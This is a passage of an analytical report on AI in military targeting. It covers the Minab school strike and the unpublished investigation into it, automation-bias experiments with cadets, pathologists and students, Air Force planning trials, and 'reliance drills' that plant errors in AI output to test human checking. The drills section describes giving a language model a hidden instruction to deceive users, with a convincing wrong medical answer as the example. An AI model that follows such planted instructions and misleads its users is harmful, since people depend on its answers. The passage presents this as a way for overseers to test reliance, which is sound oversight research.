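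This check failed because the procedure let a commander waive it, and approving the target was quicker than reviewing it. Someone with the authority to refuse gave the required approval. Hegseth told senators in the spring, "We follow the law and humans make decisions." The published accounts of Minab are consistent with his claim about human decisions, since they describe people approving the target and no machine choosing it alone. But meaningful human control requires information as well as authority, and those people approved the strike without getting the information requested in the warning.

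Any new automated alert will have the same weakness as the old warnings if commanders can dismiss it as easily. Palantir's function could improve on those warnings by being more specific. A warning that a record is ten years old is easy to ignore when most records are that old, but a warning that recent images show a playground is much harder to ignore. Commanders could also decide beforehand not to attack a fixed site with an unresolved warning until someone has looked at it. They would miss a few targets on the first day but could attack them later in the week.

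### An investigation that remains unpublished

Bloomberg reports that some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible for the strike. A source told CNN that officials had worked out within days how the mistake had happened.

The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, which summarises another CNN report, says that a general from outside Centcom led the investigation and submitted findings in April. Officials then wanted to look further into mistakes going back years. By early July nobody had ordered the detailed intelligence review that normally follows a notable strike. One source said this review could not run alongside the independent investigation. Another said the Pentagon wanted to avoid a repeat of June 2025, when a DIA assessment contradicted Trump's claim that American strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear capabilities.

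Secrecy may also have kept other commanders from learning what had gone wrong. CNN's sources said Centcom had restricted the interviews to a few officers while other commanders were still planning strikes on Iran. If those commanders were using equally old records, they could have repeated the mistake.

In October Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers planned to withhold the report until after the 3 November elections. According to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, officials said the investigation had been almost complete for months, while the Pentagon said it was still under way. The House version of the annual defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it, and the Senate's draft also seeks its release. The report had apparently not been made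 public by early December.

A UN fact-finding mission on Iran reached its conclusion first, finding that the United States had not done everything feasible to confirm that the site was a military target. The mission found that this breached the duty of precaution, which lawyers have also applied to Lavender. It said the failure "went beyond negligence" and found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime. The Pentagon declined to comment.

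Just Security agrees that the failure to verify was probably unlawful but doubts that it was a war crime. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, which the United States has not joined, prosecutors would have to prove intent and knowledge, and an honest mistake based on an old record would not meet that standard. Just Security considers a court-martial for dereliction of duty more realistic.

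If CNN's sources are right about the warnings, the UN mission's finding that the failure went beyond negligence looks well founded, because a commander who waives a warning knows that he is taking a risk, which is worse than failing to notice one. But the warnings were that the intelligence was old, and nobody has reported that any commander knew the building was a school. The case for a war crime therefore depends on whether knowingly taking such a risk is enough.

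### What the revised doctrine changed

The Pentagon approved its revised targeting doctrine in April, weeks after opening the Minab investigation. Bloomberg reported in June, in an article carried by NDTV, that the passage about AI initiating actions is in a new chapter on the future of targeting. The passage therefore did not change who initiates actions now.

The doctrine also expands AI's existing role in improving targeting data, filling gaps in intelligence and automating the flow of data between systems. It says that AI may quickly compare data from several platforms to check whether information is true, and that AI will shorten the time between detecting a target and firing at it. It adds material on reducing civilian harm.

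The document warns against relying too much on AI output without human oversight. An appendix on the history of automation in targeting says that automation "is not a replacement for human thinking or proactive communications". Commanders remain responsible for following the law of war whatever tools they use.

It is unclear whether the Minab strike influenced these changes. A Joint Staff spokesperson attributed them to a multi-year process. Outsiders cannot compare the new text with the previous revision, from September 2024, because the newest public version is from 2018.

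The data comparison that the passage describes could have helped in Minab, where the analyst's note and the official record disagreed for years. Some targeting experts told Bloomberg that software could also check each target against public sources such as Google Maps and refer any conflict to a person. For a fixed building with a website, this check takes little effort and is a good use of AI. It would work less well for a secret site or a recently converted building, and the software still could not have read the analyst's note unless somebody connected the two systems.

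The doctrine's other aim, a faster pace, makes this one harder to achieve, because a person must resolve every conflict the software finds. If it flagged 5 per cent of a day's 1,000 targets and each took an hour to resolve, the list would need 50 more hours of human work. Commanders who want both speed and accuracy will have to provide staff for this work or accept fewer targets on the first day. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September warned that human approval might not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026).

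## Experiments on how people use AI advice

Officials blamed the Minab strike partly on staff who relied too much on Maven, but such a claim is hard to judge without knowing what the same staff would have done without it. Experiments allow that comparison because researchers know the right answer and control the advice. They can count how often advice leads people into an error and how often people reject advice that would have prevented one.

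### Friend or enemy

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 1,000 adults in each of nine countries to judge whether an aircraft belonged to their own armed forces or to an enemy's. The countries included the United States, Britain, Japan, Russia and China. The samples represented the adult population, except in Russia and China, where they covered only city dwellers.

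Participants began with five untimed practice rounds with immediate feedback. In each of the ten test rounds that followed, they had 10 or 7 seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft. A message then gave a teammate's opinion, and they could keep or change their answer. In some rounds no advice arrived. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested, and whether the advice was right. Because of this random assignment, the advice was right only about half the time.

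The main measure was switching, which means changing the first answer after seeing the advice. Switching from a right answer to a wrong one is an error of commission, the kind of automation bias this test can detect. Keeping a wrong answer when the algorithm offers the right one may be a sign of algorithm aversion. People switched in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice, but that figure includes both good and bad decisions.

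How often people switched to the algorithm's answer varied with how much they knew about AI. Horowitz and Kahn scored this knowledge using a short quiz and questions about people's experience of AI and how much they had heard about it. Their statistical model predicts that people with the lowest scores switch in 20 per cent of rounds, those in the middle of the scale in 25 per cent, and those at the top in 16 per cent. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their grasp of it. On this view, beginners distrust AI, people with some knowledge trust it too much, and experts get the balance about right.

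The curve alone cannot establish this, because it shows only low switching at both ends, which the authors interpret as aversion among beginners and good judgment among experts. Better evidence of good judgment among experts comes from people who had done poorly when practising. As their background in AI increased, the accuracy with which they used the algorithm's advice rose from about 50 to nearly 70 per cent. But few people were near the top of the scale, and only 25 of the roughly 9,000 participants answered both quiz questions correctly.

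Many participants also had good reason to take advice. On average, participants got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely above the 2.5 expected from guessing. Someone who is close to guessing loses little by following an algorithm that is said to have passed extensive tests. People who got every practice round right switched to the algorithm's answer 18 per cent of the time, compared with over 25 per cent for those who got none right.

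### The West Point cadets

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the academy that trains US Army officers. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The main analysis covers the easier rounds with AI advice, in which a careful person could check the aircraft against a guide on the screen.

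| Result | Public | Cadets | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to a wrong answer, out of all these rounds | 9.0 per cent (143 of 1,592) | 3.9 per cent (20 of 516) | Significant (p < 0.001) |
| Switched to a wrong answer, out of rounds with wrong advice (adjusted estimate) | 18.2 per cent (15.0 to 21.3) | 8.3 per cent (4.4 to 12.1) | Significant (p < 0.05) |
| "Algorithm aversion", out of all these rounds | 45.1 per cent (718 of 1,592) | 44.4 per cent (229 of 516) | Not significant |

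The ranges in brackets are 95 per cent confidence intervals. The second row is the most useful, because only wrong advice can cause this error. Its model also adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, attitudes to AI and repeated answers from the same person. In that model, the cadets' odds of following wrong advice were about 61 per cent lower than the public's, but the standard error implies a range from roughly 19 to 81 per cent lower. The cadets probably did better, but how much better is quite uncertain.

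The third row probably does not measure algorithm aversion, because it seems to include nearly every round with AI advice, even those in which the advice matched the cadet's answer. The 236 cadets played 1,180 easier rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI advice, which would give about 524 rounds with advice; the table lists 516. A cadet who recognised the aircraft, received matching advice and kept the same answer would then count as averse. Kahn and colleagues conclude that both groups were more likely to reject good advice than to accept bad advice, but testing that would require a count of only the rounds in which the advice differed from the cadet's answer.

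Because of the same problem, the cadets' advantage may be larger than the first two rows show. Wrong advice can mislead only someone whose first answer was right, and the cadets' first answers were probably right more often, since they got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, against 52 per cent for the public.

The cadets also switched less overall than the public did. The paper's text gives rates of 6.5 per cent for cadets and 11.6 per cent for the public, while its tables give 14 and 23 per cent. The paper does not explain the discrepancy.

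Cadets paid more attention to the adviser's record than to whether it was a machine. They switched in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the adviser had supposedly been through extensive testing and in 4.6 per cent when it had not. The authors regard this as well-judged trust. It would be in most real settings, but in this experiment the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. An army could therefore make its officers rely more on a program just by telling them it had passed extensive tests, even if the tests did not resemble their work.

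### Whether training explains the difference

Kahn and colleagues think the cadets' results are probably due to their military education and the teaching they receive about AI, though they acknowledge they cannot prove it. West Point teaches every cadet to work with AI tools, and the cadets scored much higher than the public on knowledge and experience of AI but were also more sceptical of it. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is on balance more accurate than people, whereas members of the public were clearly more likely to agree than disagree.

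Their model gives little support to the part of this explanation that concerns AI. If knowing about AI protects people, those who knew more should have followed wrong advice less often, whichever group they belonged to, but there was no such relationship in the model. The quiz had only two questions, so the study could have missed a modest effect. General military training might also have helped, but the study's only measure of it was whether someone was a cadet.

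The cadets differed from the public sample in many other ways. They had won places at West Point rather than being assigned there at random, and 72 per cent of them were men, compared with 43 per cent of the public sample. The public came from nine countries and answered in 2022, three years before the cadets and before chatbots had made AI's mistakes familiar to millions of people. The paper argues that this gap matters little because recognising an aircraft does not depend on knowing about technology. That is a good argument about the first answer, but the second answer depends on how far someone trusts an algorithm.

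The most serious rival explanation is that the cadets tried harder than the public. The cadets were volunteers, 45 per cent of the 529 invited, and earned a bonus worth 0.1 per cent of their course points. They were also preparing for careers in which telling friend from enemy matters. Members of the public scored barely better than guessing in the practice rounds, which suggests that many had not understood the task or were not trying. The model adjusts for practice scores, but five rounds are only a rough measure of effort.

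West Point could test the training explanation by randomly assigning cadets to take a course on AI in either the autumn or the spring, and giving everyone the aircraft test in between. A difference between the two groups would then be much harder to attribute to the kind of person who becomes a cadet.

### Advice against the clock

The aircraft experiments provide little evidence about time pressure because the harder rounds both shortened the time and hid more of the aircraft. People switched to the algorithm's answer about 3.5 percentage points more often in those rounds. Researchers were already studying the question in 2004, when Mary Cummings, an engineer known for research on retargeting missiles in flight, published a paper on automation bias in time-critical decision support.

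In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) separated the effect of time pressure from that of task difficulty. Participants recruited online solved logic puzzles in which they prescribed medicines for sick aliens, with all the necessary rules and symptoms on the screen. The AI recommended the best medicine 60 per cent of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20 per cent of the time and a wrong one 20 per cent of the time. People under time pressure saw a 60-second countdown for each puzzle. It turned red at zero and kept counting, but participants could keep working.

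In the main experiment, the researchers assigned 316 people to work for 20 minutes with or without timers. Scores ranged from 0 to 1, and an acceptable medicine earned half a point.

| Help from the AI | Score, without and with timers | Seconds per puzzle | Poor advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66, 0.51 | 86, 44 | – |
| Advice shown with the puzzle | 0.77, 0.74 | 76, 41 | 41, 59 per cent |
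| Advice shown after a first answer | 0.79, 0.76 | 79, 55 | 36, 44 per cent |

When timed, people who worked alone lost 15 points of accuracy, while those who saw the AI's advice from the start lost three. But the timers also led the second group to follow poor advice much more often, a statistically significant increase (p = 0.008). The increase was smaller among people who had to answer before seeing the advice.

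Some of this reliance was sensible. In half of the cases of "poor" advice, the AI recommended a medicine that would have worked, and someone with 20 puzzles to get through may reasonably accept an adequate answer. The study still counts this as overreliance. A commander choosing between two workable routes could do the same, but accepting a nearly correct identification of a building is much riskier.

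An earlier experiment by the same team, with 159 people, produced a weaker result. Everyone alternated between five-minute blocks with and without timers, and the share of poor advice they followed went from 51 to 56 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance. The result may have been weaker partly because people kept hurrying after the timers were removed. If officers behave similarly, a headquarters that rushes its reviews in the first days of a war may keep rushing them when it has more time.

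Swaroop and colleagues also found that people who relied too heavily on the AI in the first half of the session tended to do so in the second. The half of participants who relied on it least scored higher than either the AI alone or people without it, even under time pressure. Personality questionnaires barely predicted which group a person would be in, so an organisation would have to find out by watching people work with advice that is sometimes wrong.

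### Experts with ten seconds

Most people in these studies were new to the task, but *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 pathology professionals, more than half of whom had over 15 years' experience. The participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. For half the images, they had a 10-second countdown. The AI was very accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

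The experts adopted the AI's wrong answer equally often with and without a deadline. In 19 of 280 estimates under each condition, or about 7 per cent, an expert started on the correct side of a 25 per cent threshold and then moved to the wrong side, where the AI's estimate was. But the experts gave the AI's number more weight when they were hurried. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the advice) to 1 (adopting it completely), the average weight rose from 0.48 to 0.54 (p = 0.017).

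Rosbach and colleagues also found that the errors were larger under time pressure. The experts missed the true figure by an average of 28 percentage points in the 19 hurried cases, against 19 points in the unhurried ones. With so few cases and such widely scattered errors, this difference could be due to chance. The 7 per cent figure is also uncertain, because pathologists often disagree about such images, and an expert who saw the same image again after two weeks might have crossed the threshold without any advice. A group that made the second estimate without the AI would have shown how often that happens.

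The AI still helped overall, cutting the experts' average error from 13.6 points to 11.7 without a deadline and from 15.3 to 12.2 with one. More experienced people relied on it less. People who felt more confident while using it relied on it more, so an officer's confidence in a recommendation is poor evidence that he has checked it.

### Why the studies disagree

*Offloading Score* (2026), a study of programmers, describes the evidence that time pressure makes people rely more on tools as "robust" and uses this effect to check a new measure of reliance. It gave 20 people one hour and another 20 people four hours for coding tasks with any AI tools they liked, on the assumption that a valid measure should be higher for the one-hour group. Because the study assumes that time pressure increases reliance, it is not independent evidence for that effect.

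The evidence on whether time pressure makes people rely more on AI is mixed. Rosbach and colleagues cite one earlier study in which people depended more on automation when time was short and another in which they depended on it less. Swaroop and colleagues describe work by Cao and colleagues, who shortened two stages of a decision separately. Giving people less time to look before their first answer did not consistently make them rely more on the AI, while giving them less time to reconsider after seeing its advice usually made them rely on it less.

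Whether people answer before or after seeing the machine's answer could explain much of this disagreement. People who answer first need time to change their minds, so a deadline favours their original answer. It favours the machine's answer when they see that first, because they need time to find a reason to reject it. The Patriot crew who shot down the Tornado saw the machine's answer first, since the computer had labelled the track before they considered it. An officer who opens a list of targets that software has already ranked is in the same position.

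In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people who took longer to decide were better at rejecting the AI's wrong advice, but they also rejected more of its correct advice. The study appears to have measured how long people chose to take rather than setting the time for them, so difficult questions could have caused both the delays and the rejections. Still, a commander who doubles the time for each review should not assume that all the extra rejections are of wrong advice.

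### What carries over to trained crews

The finding most likely to hold for a trained crew is that seeing a machine's answer influences a person's own. The effect appeared among beginners solving puzzles and among specialists who had done the same work for years, though experience weakened it. Crews will probably also rely on the machine more when they see its answer first and have little time, but the increase could be very different from the 18 points in the alien puzzles. Practised operators should lose less of their unaided accuracy when they hurry, and so need the machine less.

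The error rates in these experiments do not carry over to military use. The advice in the aircraft experiments was wrong about half the time, and no army would knowingly keep a system that inaccurate. A more accurate system gives people fewer chances to follow wrong advice, but it may make each mistake harder to catch. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. The 8 per cent estimated for the cadets could therefore be much too low for officers who have watched a program get hundreds of answers right.

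The participants could also usually find the information they needed on the screen. They had a guide to the aircraft's features, and the puzzles contained everything needed to solve them. The staff who reviewed the Minab target would have had to look in another database or open a recent photograph. An experiment with no outside evidence to find cannot measure whether people look for it. Similarly, Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their test could not detect errors of omission, because participants had no chance to notice something the software had failed to mention.

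These experiments also lacked the stress of combat. The cadets' survey took a median of 12 minutes, and a wrong answer had no consequences for them. They were not under pressure from a superior asking for more targets, which the Israeli officer B. described, or from a missile approaching their ship. They also worked alone, whereas the captain of the *Vincennes* received his information through several people who trusted one another. Fear and teamwork might improve or worsen how people rely on a machine, and these experiments cannot show which.

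Experience with an AI system may not correct users' bad habits if they see the results of their decisions late. Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, had 26 video-game players command a naval force with two AI advisers, one for attack and one for defence. The players had 30 seconds for each decision and waited up to seven minutes to see the final result. When they lost, they often blamed the wrong adviser and changed decisions that had little to do with the defeat. Every player had the same deadline, so the study does not show how the time limit affected these mistakes. Officers who learn the result of a strike days later, or never, have an even harder time working out which advice to distrust.

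### The Air Force's planning trials

The US Air Force has compared software with military staff in trials called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). The second trial took place in Las Vegas in August 2025, with help from the Air Force's human performance researchers (Henley, 2025, *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*). The task was to produce courses of action, which are detailed plans for striking given targets with the aircraft and weapons available.

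Major General Robert Claude said that staff using traditional methods had produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while AI tools produced ten in roughly eight seconds (Breaking Defense, 2025). The AI tools were therefore about 400 times as fast per plan, but Claude added that not all of their plans would work.

Official accounts of the trial were more enthusiastic. TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* contrasts Claude's caution with a press release in which a colonel said the trial had "proved human-machine teaming is no longer theoretical". Shephard Media's *US Air Force DASH 2 experiment compares AI and human judgement* reports that the machines created 30 times more options than teams without them. Claude's figures of ten plans against three give a ratio of only about three to one, so the two comparisons must be based on different counts. The Royal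 Australian Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed, accuracy* calls the AI's recommendations "comparably accurate".

Figures from the third trial suggest that matching the staff's accuracy may not be a demanding standard. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, people took around 19 minutes to generate courses of action, and only 48 per cent of their options were viable and tactically valid. The software took less than a minute, and 97 per cent of the best systems' options were viable and valid. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the team behind the trials, said the team had observed no hallucinations, meaning false output that looks plausible. Breaking Defense (2026) contrasts this with other recent Air Force tests, in which planning algorithms made subtle errors.

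If the figures are right, they are strong evidence for letting software draft plans. But they compare the best machines with typical human performance, and using the average machine would be fairer. They also depend on who judged the plans. Operators, companies and developers took part in the second trial, and some of them had an interest in the result. A convincing test would have experienced planners from outside the project judge the plans without knowing which came from software, and would give them enough time to look for subtle errors, such as a tanker in the wrong place.

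The comparison should also include the time needed for that judgment. If an officer needs five minutes to check a plan properly, checking ten machine-generated plans would take her 50 minutes, about three times as long as the staff in the second trial spent writing three plans of their own. She could save time by checking only the plan she prefers, but she would have to choose it before knowing which of the ten would work.

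Better software gives her fewer bad plans to catch, but also less practice at recognising them. If 97 per cent of plans are sound and the errors are independent, she would meet a bad plan only once in every 33 or so, yet a batch of ten would still have about a 26 per cent chance of containing at least one that would fail. If she approved every plan without reading it, she would still be right 97 per cent of the time, so her record would look much the same whether or not she was checking.

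## Drills that plant errors in the machine's output

A commander could test whether an officer checks the machine's plans by inserting a few bad ones and seeing whether she rejects them. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes this kind of test. A reliance drill deliberately inserts wrong machine outputs, called planted errors, to measure whether people depend too much on an AI system.

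### The five steps of a reliance drill

The organiser first chooses a task and decides what mistake to plant. The mistake should not be too obvious, but it has to make the machine's answer worse than what a person would have reached alone. If the task allows no errors, a small mistake is enough. If speed matters too, a quick answer with a minor flaw may still be better than a slow, perfect one, so the organiser plants larger mistakes or a range from mild to severe. With a language model, the organiser can edit the output by hand or add a hidden instruction telling the model to mislead the user. In one example, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini received such an instruction and gave a convincing wrong answer to a medical question, about a heart condition, that it usually answers correctly.

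The second step is to weigh realism against risk. An unannounced drill during normal work shows how people really behave, but somebody may act on the false advice before the organiser can stop them. Hunter and colleagues rule out live drills in nuclear command and control and in their military example, in which software analyses satellite data and intelligence reports and alerts operators to threats. Drills for such work belong in a separate training environment and should run long enough to test the operators' attention. In safer workplaces, the system can block any output from leaving during a drill, and staff can suspend drills in an emergency.

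During the drill, people do their usual work and report any mistakes they find. Military operators would have to compare the software's conclusions with other data. Anyone who accepts a planted error is flagged as possibly over-reliant. The organiser then makes sure nobody has acted on the false output, debriefs everyone, and watches for anxiety or excessive distrust. The last step is correction, starting with a warning, followed by a training course if the problem continues. If many people miss the same error, the organisation should change its procedures, for example by adding a checklist, or in extreme cases withdraw the software.

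Hunter and colleagues define over-reliance as following AI advice on a problem that the person would have solved better alone. Missing a planted error does not prove over-reliance, because the person might have made the same mistake without the software. An organiser could test for it by giving similar cases to some of the staff with the software switched off.

Hunter and colleagues outline a trial of the drill but do not report running one. About 150 or more medical students would answer 50 to 100 difficult questions in an hour. One group would work alone, another would get AI advice, and a third would get the same advice plus one or two planted errors, with feedback. If the drill worked, the third group would follow bad advice less often than the second. If the third group also scored worse overall, the drill would have taught people to reject good advice. The closest practices that researchers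 have tested come from airports and laboratory studies of automation.

### False threats in airport baggage

Airports already test screeners with a technology called threat image projection, which inserts a recorded X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife into the picture of a passenger's bag, typically in 1 to 4 per cent of bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns at once whether the image was planted. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without it. In the European Union, screeners whose scores fall below a threshold must have extra training.

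In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analysed 1.2 million of these images, shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. They compared the screeners' scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to get real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who found more fakes also found more of the real items, and an increase of one standard deviation in a screener's score went with nearly 50 per cent higher odds of passing a covert test. The scores therefore measure a useful skill but overstate it, because screeners found a larger share of the fakes than of the real items.

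One reason may be that many of the fake images look unrealistic. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 screeners to rate 600 images. The screeners judged that 34 per cent contained visual artefacts or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These problems affected 65 per cent of images showing the threat among loose items in a tray, but only 8 per cent of those showing it in a bag. A screener who learns to spot the artefacts can score well without getting better at finding real threats.

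Planted errors in military software could have the same weakness. A language model told to mislead will probably produce a fluent, confident falsehood, whereas an image-recognition program might mistake a water tanker for a missile launcher in poor light. Practice at catching the first kind of error may not prepare people to catch the second.

### Why people miss rare errors

People are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016), the miss rate in an artificial screening task quadrupled when the share of bags with a threat was cut from 50 to 1 per cent. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* explains that people searching for rare targets look at fewer objects, decide faster that nothing is there, and become less willing to report a target. Even trained radiologists and airport screeners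 have this problem, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026).

This research used images, but if its findings also apply to lists of targets or plans, a crew that catches most errors in a drill with many errors could catch a much smaller share when the software is nearly always right. A realistic drill therefore needs errors to be rare, so measuring how well a crew catches them takes a long time.

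*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven methods that Wolfe and colleagues tried to help people find more rare targets, including having two people search together and forcing them to respond more slowly. Only mixing in short bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and it also produced more false alarms. A headquarters could borrow this method by giving reviewers a burst of planted errors at the start of a shift, but it should not count the results as a measure of how they normally perform.

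In the breast-screening study, inserting test cases did not improve detection compared with having two people screen each image. An armed force with enough staff might therefore gain as much from a second reviewer as from planted errors, provided the two reviewers do not rely on the same outdated record, as those in the Minab case may have done.

Drills also need a realistic pace. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss security research centre, describes a study in which airport screeners' detection fell after ten minutes when the workload was high. A quiet five-minute test would miss this decline.

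### Trainees who met automation failures

Laboratory experiments come closer to the military case because they use an automated adviser. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) trained 24 engineering students to supervise a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The students could check the diagnosis by clicking on tank levels, flow rates and graphs.

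The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail. For half of them it worked perfectly during training, while for the others it failed to report two of the ten faults. In the 100-minute test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed the tenth. Of the students who had only been warned, 80 per cent missed it too, compared with 18 per cent of those who had seen the aid fail in training. When the aid missed another fault soon afterwards, the gap narrowed to 22 against 18 per cent, probably because everyone had now seen it fail.

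The training did not reduce errors of commission. The aid gave a wrong diagnosis for the last fault, and 74 per cent of the students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. Learning that the alarm could stay silent did not make the students check the aid's diagnoses more.

In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010) gave 88 students a similar task. For half of them, the aid made a wrong diagnosis at the start, then gave 5 or 20 correct ones before making another mistake. Two of these 44 students followed the second wrong diagnosis, while nine of the 44 who had not seen the aid fail before followed its wrong advice.

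| Study | Failure met earlier | Later error | Without that experience | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bahner and colleagues | Alarm stayed silent | Missed a fault the aid did not report | 80 per cent | 18 per cent |
| Bahner and colleagues | Alarm stayed silent | Followed a wrong diagnosis | About 74 per cent | About 74 per cent |
| Reichenbach and colleagues | Wrong diagnosis | Followed another wrong diagnosis | 20 per cent | 5 per cent |

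Both experiments were small and used students, so the exact percentages mean little for a trained crew. But together the experiments suggest that people become more careful about the kind of failure they have experienced. A drill that plants only false targets would probably not teach a crew to look for a school that the software left out.

The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* reaches a more pessimistic conclusion, that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias in either beginners or experts. The experiments support this if "prevent" means eliminate, since some students still made each error after experiencing it. They also suggest that a warning alone achieves little. But a fall from 80 to 18 per cent is large enough that even half that effect would be well worth having in a military crew.

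In the experiment by Reichenbach and colleagues, 11 students followed the final wrong diagnosis, although five of them had looked at all the data they needed to reject it. Four of those five seem not to have properly taken the data in. An organiser who only logs which files an officer opens would count someone like this as having checked, so the organiser should also ask in the debrief what the files showed.

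### What one exercise can measure

Suppose a crew catches 14 of 20 planted errors, or 70 per cent. With so few errors, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 48 to 85 per cent (using the Wilson method, a standard formula for proportions). If the commander requires a catch rate of 80 per cent, this exercise cannot show whether the crew meets the standard. Even catching all 20 would leave a lower limit of about 84 per cent, which is too low to certify a crew against a 90 per cent standard.

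With 70 catches out of 100, the interval narrows to between 60 and 78 per cent. This calculation assumes that the errors are independent. If half of them are versions of the same outdated record, a crew that knows the record is outdated will catch them all, and the exercise will provide much less information than one with 100 independent errors.

The airport data give similar numbers for individuals. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people. On average, they needed 125 fakes per screener to reach 0.7, the usual minimum for comparing groups. They needed 214 to reach 0.8, the minimum they recommend when a score has consequences for the person, such as compulsory retraining.

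If one recommendation in 50 contains a planted error and each recommendation takes six minutes to review, a crew must review 5,000 recommendations to encounter 100 errors, which takes 500 hours. Ten reviewers could finish in five ten-hour days, but each would see only about ten planted errors. A week's exercise can therefore give a fair estimate of how often the crew catches errors, but individual scores are useful mainly for coaching.

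Drills should also measure how often the crew rejects sound recommendations, because a crew could catch every planted error by rejecting everything. Suppose a crew reviews 1,000 recommendations, of which 20 contain planted errors and the rest are sound. If it rejects 14 of the planted errors and 5 per cent of the sound recommendations (49), more than three-quarters of its rejections are mistakes. Whether that is acceptable depends on the task, since rejecting a sound target in a planned campaign may cause a day's delay, while rejecting a correct missile warning may lead to deaths.

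### How skill fades between drills

Neither laboratory experiment shows how long the benefit lasts. Bahner and colleagues tested their students immediately after training, and Reichenbach and colleagues tested theirs within the same session. The students who had seen an early failure kept checking slightly more of the relevant data for two hours (97 against 92 per cent), even after 20 correct diagnoses. But their trust in the aid gradually recovered, so their extra caution might also fade over weeks of good results.

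A crew can lose the habit of checking the software's output. It can also lose the ability to do the job without the software, which people need to recognise a wrong answer. The students in both experiments had spent about four hours learning to diagnose faults by hand before they used the aid. Officers who always work with software get little practice doing the job by hand, so some exercises should switch it off.

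An army could find out how often to run these drills by randomly assigning crews to repeat one after one, three or six months, with new errors of similar difficulty. If the six-month crews did clearly worse, the army would know that twice a year is not often enough. Until it has such results, it could hold a drill whenever something important changes, such as the staff, the region or the software.

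*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024) describes how companies developed the Maven Smart System in 90-day cycles alongside regular exercises. A crew that learned the system's weaknesses in spring could face different ones by autumn. CSET recommends regularly certifying units that use decision-support software, and an update that changes how the software fails would be a good reason to certify them again.

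### Choosing errors that resemble real failures

The best source of planted errors is a record of real ones. CSET also recommends that units document their systems' flaws and their users' mistakes. An organiser could turn the Minab strike into a drill by giving a building an old military label and adding a recent image of a playground to a separate database. A file based on the reports about Lavender could describe a militant whose phone now belongs to his brother. To test for errors of omission, the organiser could remove a clinic from the software's map but leave it visible in the photographs.

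Each planted error should have some evidence against it that a careful officer could find. If nobody can catch the error with the screen and time provided, the problem is in the system or the schedule, and retraining the crew will not solve it.

The difficulty should increase gradually, as it did in the stress exposure training that followed the *Vincennes* shootdown. The organiser should also include plenty of harmless cases and correct output, so that the crew does not learn to expect an enemy or a planted error in every file. Otherwise the exercise may become a rote drill like those investigators criticised in Patriot training.

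### What the 18th Airborne Corps measures

Since 2020, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which deploys at short notice to crises abroad, has used Maven in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Participants practise finding, identifying and prioritising targets, assigning them to units and firing. They start with simulations and finish by firing live rounds at practice targets. The widely repeated comparison between about 20 people and a cell of some 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war comes from this work.

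That comparison is about efficiency. Probasco writes that the corps matched the performance of the 2003 cell, which many consider the most efficient in American military history, but gives no figures for how often either cell chose a wrong target. General Kurilla, who commanded the corps before moving to Centcom, judged the project's progress by how efficient its targeting was.

Other accounts of the exercises also emphasise speed. MeriTalk (2024) quotes General John Cogbill of the corps, who said the original purpose was to find targets with AI and pass them digitally to a shooter, "thereby shortening a kill chain". C4ISRNET reports that passing a target this way eventually took less than a minute. The Department of War (the Pentagon) describes a more recent exercise, Scarlet Dragon 26-1, in which soldiers practised loading a rocket launcher and deploying it from a cargo plane while it received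 targeting data from Maven.

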